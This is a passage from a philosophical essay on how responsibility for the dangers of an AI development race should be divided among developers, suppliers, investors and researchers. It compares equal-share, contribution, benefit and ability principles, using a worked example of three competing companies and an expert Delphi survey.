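The participation test comes from Iris Young's work on garment sweatshops. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, notes that a factory owner may say he cannot raise wages because his competitors would undercut him. She would still punish owners who break labour laws, but she thinks blame leaves much of the problem unaddressed, because bad working conditions also result from many people following the normal rules of the garment trade. On her "social connection model", everyone who takes part in such a process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting with others.

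Developers make the same complaint as the factory owner. An advantage of Young's model is that nobody has to prove whose haste caused which shortcut. But she had in mind processes with thousands or millions of participants. With half a dozen developers, one can sometimes trace a shortcut to a rival's decision, so there is less reason to set blame aside.

Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. A community of scientists cut off from the world economy would take no part in the garment trade, but if they could greatly improve it with little sacrifice, it seems they ought to help. Some garment workers take part every day but would risk harassment and poverty if they protested, so it seems wrong to say they must protest. Gunnemyr suspects that participation seems important only because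 most participants also cause the injustice, profit from it, have ties to its victims, or can change it.

This objection seems right, and it applies to the race too. The university laboratory should report the hole even though it isn't racing, and a junior engineer at Google may have no useful way to slow the race even though she works in it. Their capacity to help explains both cases. But a duty that rests on capacity alone is ordinary beneficence, so contribution to the hazard is the better test for a special obligation.

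Contributions also differ in whether they only make the race possible or push developers to go faster. A petrol station that fills both cars before a street race helps make the race possible, but it doesn't give either driver a reason to speed up. A friend who shouts from the roadside that the other car is gaining gives the driver such a reason. A chip maker that sells to every developer on the same terms is like the petrol station, but it becomes more like the friend if it tells each customer how many chips a rival has ordered. An investor who will pay only if a model launches by June, or a government that warns its companies against pausing, also pushes developers to hurry. It seems fair to count those who push developers to hurry as members of the responsible group alongside the developers, and to ask the ordinary chip maker only for the help its position lets it give.

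It is harder to say how much individual researchers owe. Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, imagines in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler and then learned about Hiroshima, knowing he had "some small share of the responsibility". A researcher's contribution to the race is usually small too, but she may be the only person outside management who knows that a filter lets through what it should block. How much she can do about it depends partly on her employer. Saunders says that OpenAI once had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company, though it later took steps to undo this. If a company silences its researchers, it has less justification for blaming them for not speaking up.

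### How experts assign responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

The experts considered 24 risks, each rating only those in their own field. Those who rated competition between developers or states gave it, on average, about a 17% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if nobody took new precautions. With practical, affordable precautions, their estimate fell to 7%.

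The experts then scored seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible) for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most risks. Firms that supply computing power, cloud services or data received comparatively low scores. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received a 2 or 3, although the experts thought they were among the most vulnerable.

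This is good evidence that specialists expect developers to act, but poor evidence about why, because the study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and specialists did not rate these separately. A rating of 5 for developers could mean that they create the danger or that they are best able to reduce it. The study also treated all general-purpose developers as one type, so its results do not show whether a leading company owes more than one that trails it.

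Better data would not settle every disagreement. In the study, experts counted as agreeing when more than 60% chose the median score and at least 90% were within one point of it. They agreed most often about who was primarily responsible and less often about who was moderately responsible. The study attributes much of the remaining disagreement to values. For example, whether a cloud company should answer for what its customers build depends on how much weight one gives to remote causes.

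The study also warns of an "accountability sink", in which so many actors share responsibility that none of them takes it. It therefore recommends leaving primary responsibility with developers and governments, while others add further protection. The risk of such a sink is a practical reason to keep the responsible group small, but a small group will not necessarily act. Developers under competitive pressure may lobby governments for weaker rules, in which case both fail in their responsibility.

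### Four ways to divide a duty

Members of a group need not all owe the same. Held, in a passage that Schmid quotes, wrote that every member of a random collection is responsible for its failure, "although, perhaps, in significantly different proportions". Guilt may not be a fixed amount that people can split, but work and money are, so somebody has to decide who provides them.

The simplest answer is that all members owe equal shares. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, tests this answer with an example in which five teenagers do odd jobs together. While they are moving a bookcase, Tim chats instead of watching his feet. He stumbles, and the bookcase slides downstairs and breaks a child's foot. Dawn, another of the five, wore sturdy shoes and watched every step. If all five split the medical bill equally, Dawn pays for a risk she took trouble to avoid, and Tim has less reason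 to be careful next time.

Avia Pasternak defends equal shares by appealing to solidarity. When people push a stranger's car out of the mud together, she thinks each deserves an equal share of the thanks. Collins replies that if they push too far and run over the owner's cat, the person who was supposed to check that the way was clear should take most of the blame. The appeal to solidarity is even weaker for AI developers, because they are trying to beat one another.

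The other three principles are familiar from arguments about who should pay for climate change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* explains that the costs could fall on those who polluted, those who benefited, or those most able to pay.

Critics of the polluter-pays principle say that many countries did not know before about 1990 that their emissions were harmful. Developers can hardly claim the same ignorance about the race, since several of them have warned about it. Critics of the benefit principle, which charges those who benefit, say that people often cannot help benefiting. That is a good defence for somebody born in a rich country, but a poor one for a company that chose to sell AI models. The benefit principle also brings back into the responsible group the chip maker, which may profit whichever developer wins.

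Some philosophers think ability is a poor reason to make anyone pay. Collins gives ability a limited role. While the bookcase is still on the child's foot, everyone should lift as hard as they can, and the strongest should lift most. The medical bill can wait, and Tim should pay it.

Young later proposed four considerations for deciding how much to do, which the Carnegie Council summarises from one of her talks. Applied to the race, they would work roughly as follows:

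- Power: a developer whose releases set the pace for others should use that influence.
- Privilege: a rich company can absorb the cost of a delay more easily than a poor one.
- Interest: people who would gain from a safer race should help to bring it about, and these include the public and any careful company that loses customers to hasty ones.
- Collective ability: members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an organisation they can use.

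One objection to including interest is that it comes close to blaming victims, since they have the most to gain from change. Young replies that she isn't blaming victims and that they often know most about the harm. This reply is more convincing for garment workers than for the public in an AI race, who may not know about a leak in a filter until somebody exploits it.

Gunnemyr points out a bigger problem: all four considerations are about an agent's capacity to change things. None makes a careless company owe more than a careful one of the same size and influence. Young's list is useful for deciding what each developer should do next, but not for deciding who should bear the cost.

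### A leader, a careless follower and a newcomer

Suppose only three companies are racing. The leader has the best models and 400 safety staff. A follower a few months behind has 80 safety staff, cuts its tests short, and frightens the leader into hurrying. A newcomer has 20 safety staff and little effect on anyone. The three need a $300 million joint programme to find flaws in their models and warn one another.

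In this example, the leader causes 30% of the danger from the race, the follower 60% and the newcomer 10%. Their shares of the revenue are 60%, 35% and 5%. The table measures ability by safety staff.

| Principle | Leader | Follower | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Contribution to the danger | $90 million | $180 million | $30 million |
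| Benefit from the race | $180 million | $105 million | $15 million |
| Ability to help | $240 million | $48 million | $12 million |

The follower owes the most only when shares are based on contribution. The leader owes the most when they are based on benefit or ability, and it owes much more under ability. Equal shares are hardest on the newcomer, which would owe over three times as much as it would for its contribution. Courts and reformers have faced the same choice, since market-share liability roughly follows sales, while Friedman's scheme is meant to follow risk.

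Measuring ability to pay by the number of safety staff also penalizes developers for hiring them. The leader owes the most because it hired the most people to prevent accidents, and the follower could owe less by dismissing some of its safety staff. Spare money would be a fairer measure.

Collins would combine the principles by weighting each according to how strongly it supports the duty. If contribution matters twice as much as ability, the companies divide $200 million by contribution and $100 million by ability, so the leader pays $140 million, the follower $136 million and the newcomer $24 million. If contribution matters three times as much, the leader pays $127.5 million and the follower $147 million. This modest change in the weights reverses which of them pays more, so the method cannot settle an argument between companies that disagree about the weights. Collins also designed it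 for organised groups, which can vote on the weights, while these three companies would have to negotiate them.

Her bookcase case suggests a simpler division, in which whichever developer can act should do so, and the developers should share the costs according to how much each contributed to the hazard. If the leader finds the hole in the filter, it should send the warning at once, because nobody else can. The follower should then repay more of the leader's costs than the newcomer does. The follower should also finish its own tests, because no payment can replace them.

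### Joining the race to make it safer

Suppose the newcomer joined only because it thought the other two were reckless. Saunders would still say it is racing. By his definition, a company races when it thinks the world will be better off if it wins and, for that reason, does something that would otherwise be bad. This holds even if it believes, perhaps rightly, that its speed doesn't affect its rivals.

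A good motive may reduce the newcomer's blame for joining, provided it had good reason to think it could help. If it has made its rivals' models safer, it may also have offset some of the danger it added. But it cannot claim ignorance of the danger as an excuse, because it joined in response to that danger.

A company that presents itself as the careful one also owes more help than a company that joined for the money. If a man collapses in the street and a woman pushes through the crowd saying she is a doctor, other people stand back. She then has to treat him, even if she could have walked past with less criticism. Similarly, the company's claim to be careful attracts staff, investors and political goodwill that might have gone elsewhere. If it then keeps its safety findings to itself, its supporters have helped another competitor and received little of the protection they expected.

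Saunders proposes rules for testing whether such a company is sincere. It should write down in advance when it would stop racing, and seriously try negotiation first. It should also check how close its rivals really are, since a rival that keeps up by copying the leader may be unable to overtake it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb. Saunders doesn't expect an AI company to stop work altogether in a similar situation, but thinks it could shift from making models more capable to making existing ones more reliable.

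A developer that joined the race for safety's sake but has no such conditions is asking for credit for its reluctance, even though it behaves like any other competitor.

### When the others refuse

Suppose the leader proposes the common programme, and the follower refuses. The newcomer says that it won't join without the follower.

Goodin (2012) argues in *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* that others' refusal to do their part excuses the leader only if the leader was genuinely willing to do its own. Holly Lawford-Smith would excuse any member that reasonably believes too few others will do their part. Aas objects that such a member might never have intended to help, so he also requires it to be ready to do its part if others do theirs, as he requires of Caligula's guards.

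So the leader needs to have made an offer that its rivals could reasonably accept. An invitation to hand over their training methods, or to join a body the leader controls, would not count. If the newcomer is simply short of staff, the leader should offer it a way to take part that requires fewer people.

A leader that makes a fair and honest offer has met its duty to try to organise the others. Like Schmid's willing passenger, it is not to blame for their failure to act together. It need not pay the whole $300 million or run a joint programme by itself. But it should keep the offer open and repeat it when circumstances change, such as after an accident or a change of chief executive at the follower.

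When others refuse to cooperate, some people can do almost nothing. In Petersson's girder example, if one of the two people walks away, the other cannot free the trapped man. A developer can usually do more, because it can still send a warning about a leaky filter by itself. The leading developer also still has to deal with the danger its own pace creates.

A developer may have to do more than its original share if others do nothing. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, describes six drowning children and three swimmers, each of whom can save two easily but no more than three. Two of the swimmers do nothing. Finley thinks the remaining swimmer should save a third child, and that the idle swimmers wrong both the children they should have rescued and the swimmer who had to work harder.

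L. J. Cohen, Liam Murphy and David Miller think it unfair to demand extra work from people who have already done their part. Finley agrees that the extra work is unfair but blames the people who left it undone. Finley's view seems better when lives are at stake, though Finley does not say how much extra anyone must do.

The newcomer might argue that its refusal made no difference, because the follower would have refused anyway. One of the idle swimmers could say the same, since the willing swimmer would have saved three children even if that idle swimmer had helped. Finley replies that each refusal is still one of the causes of the extra burden, just as each vote for a winning candidate helps to elect her even when she wins easily.

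Cohen also worries that people will be tempted to do less if they know that others will make up for it. The follower might cut its safety staff and rely on the leader's warnings. The leader should still give urgent warnings freely, because withholding them would punish the public for the follower's conduct. But it may refuse to share an expensive monitoring technique until the follower agrees to run its own tests.
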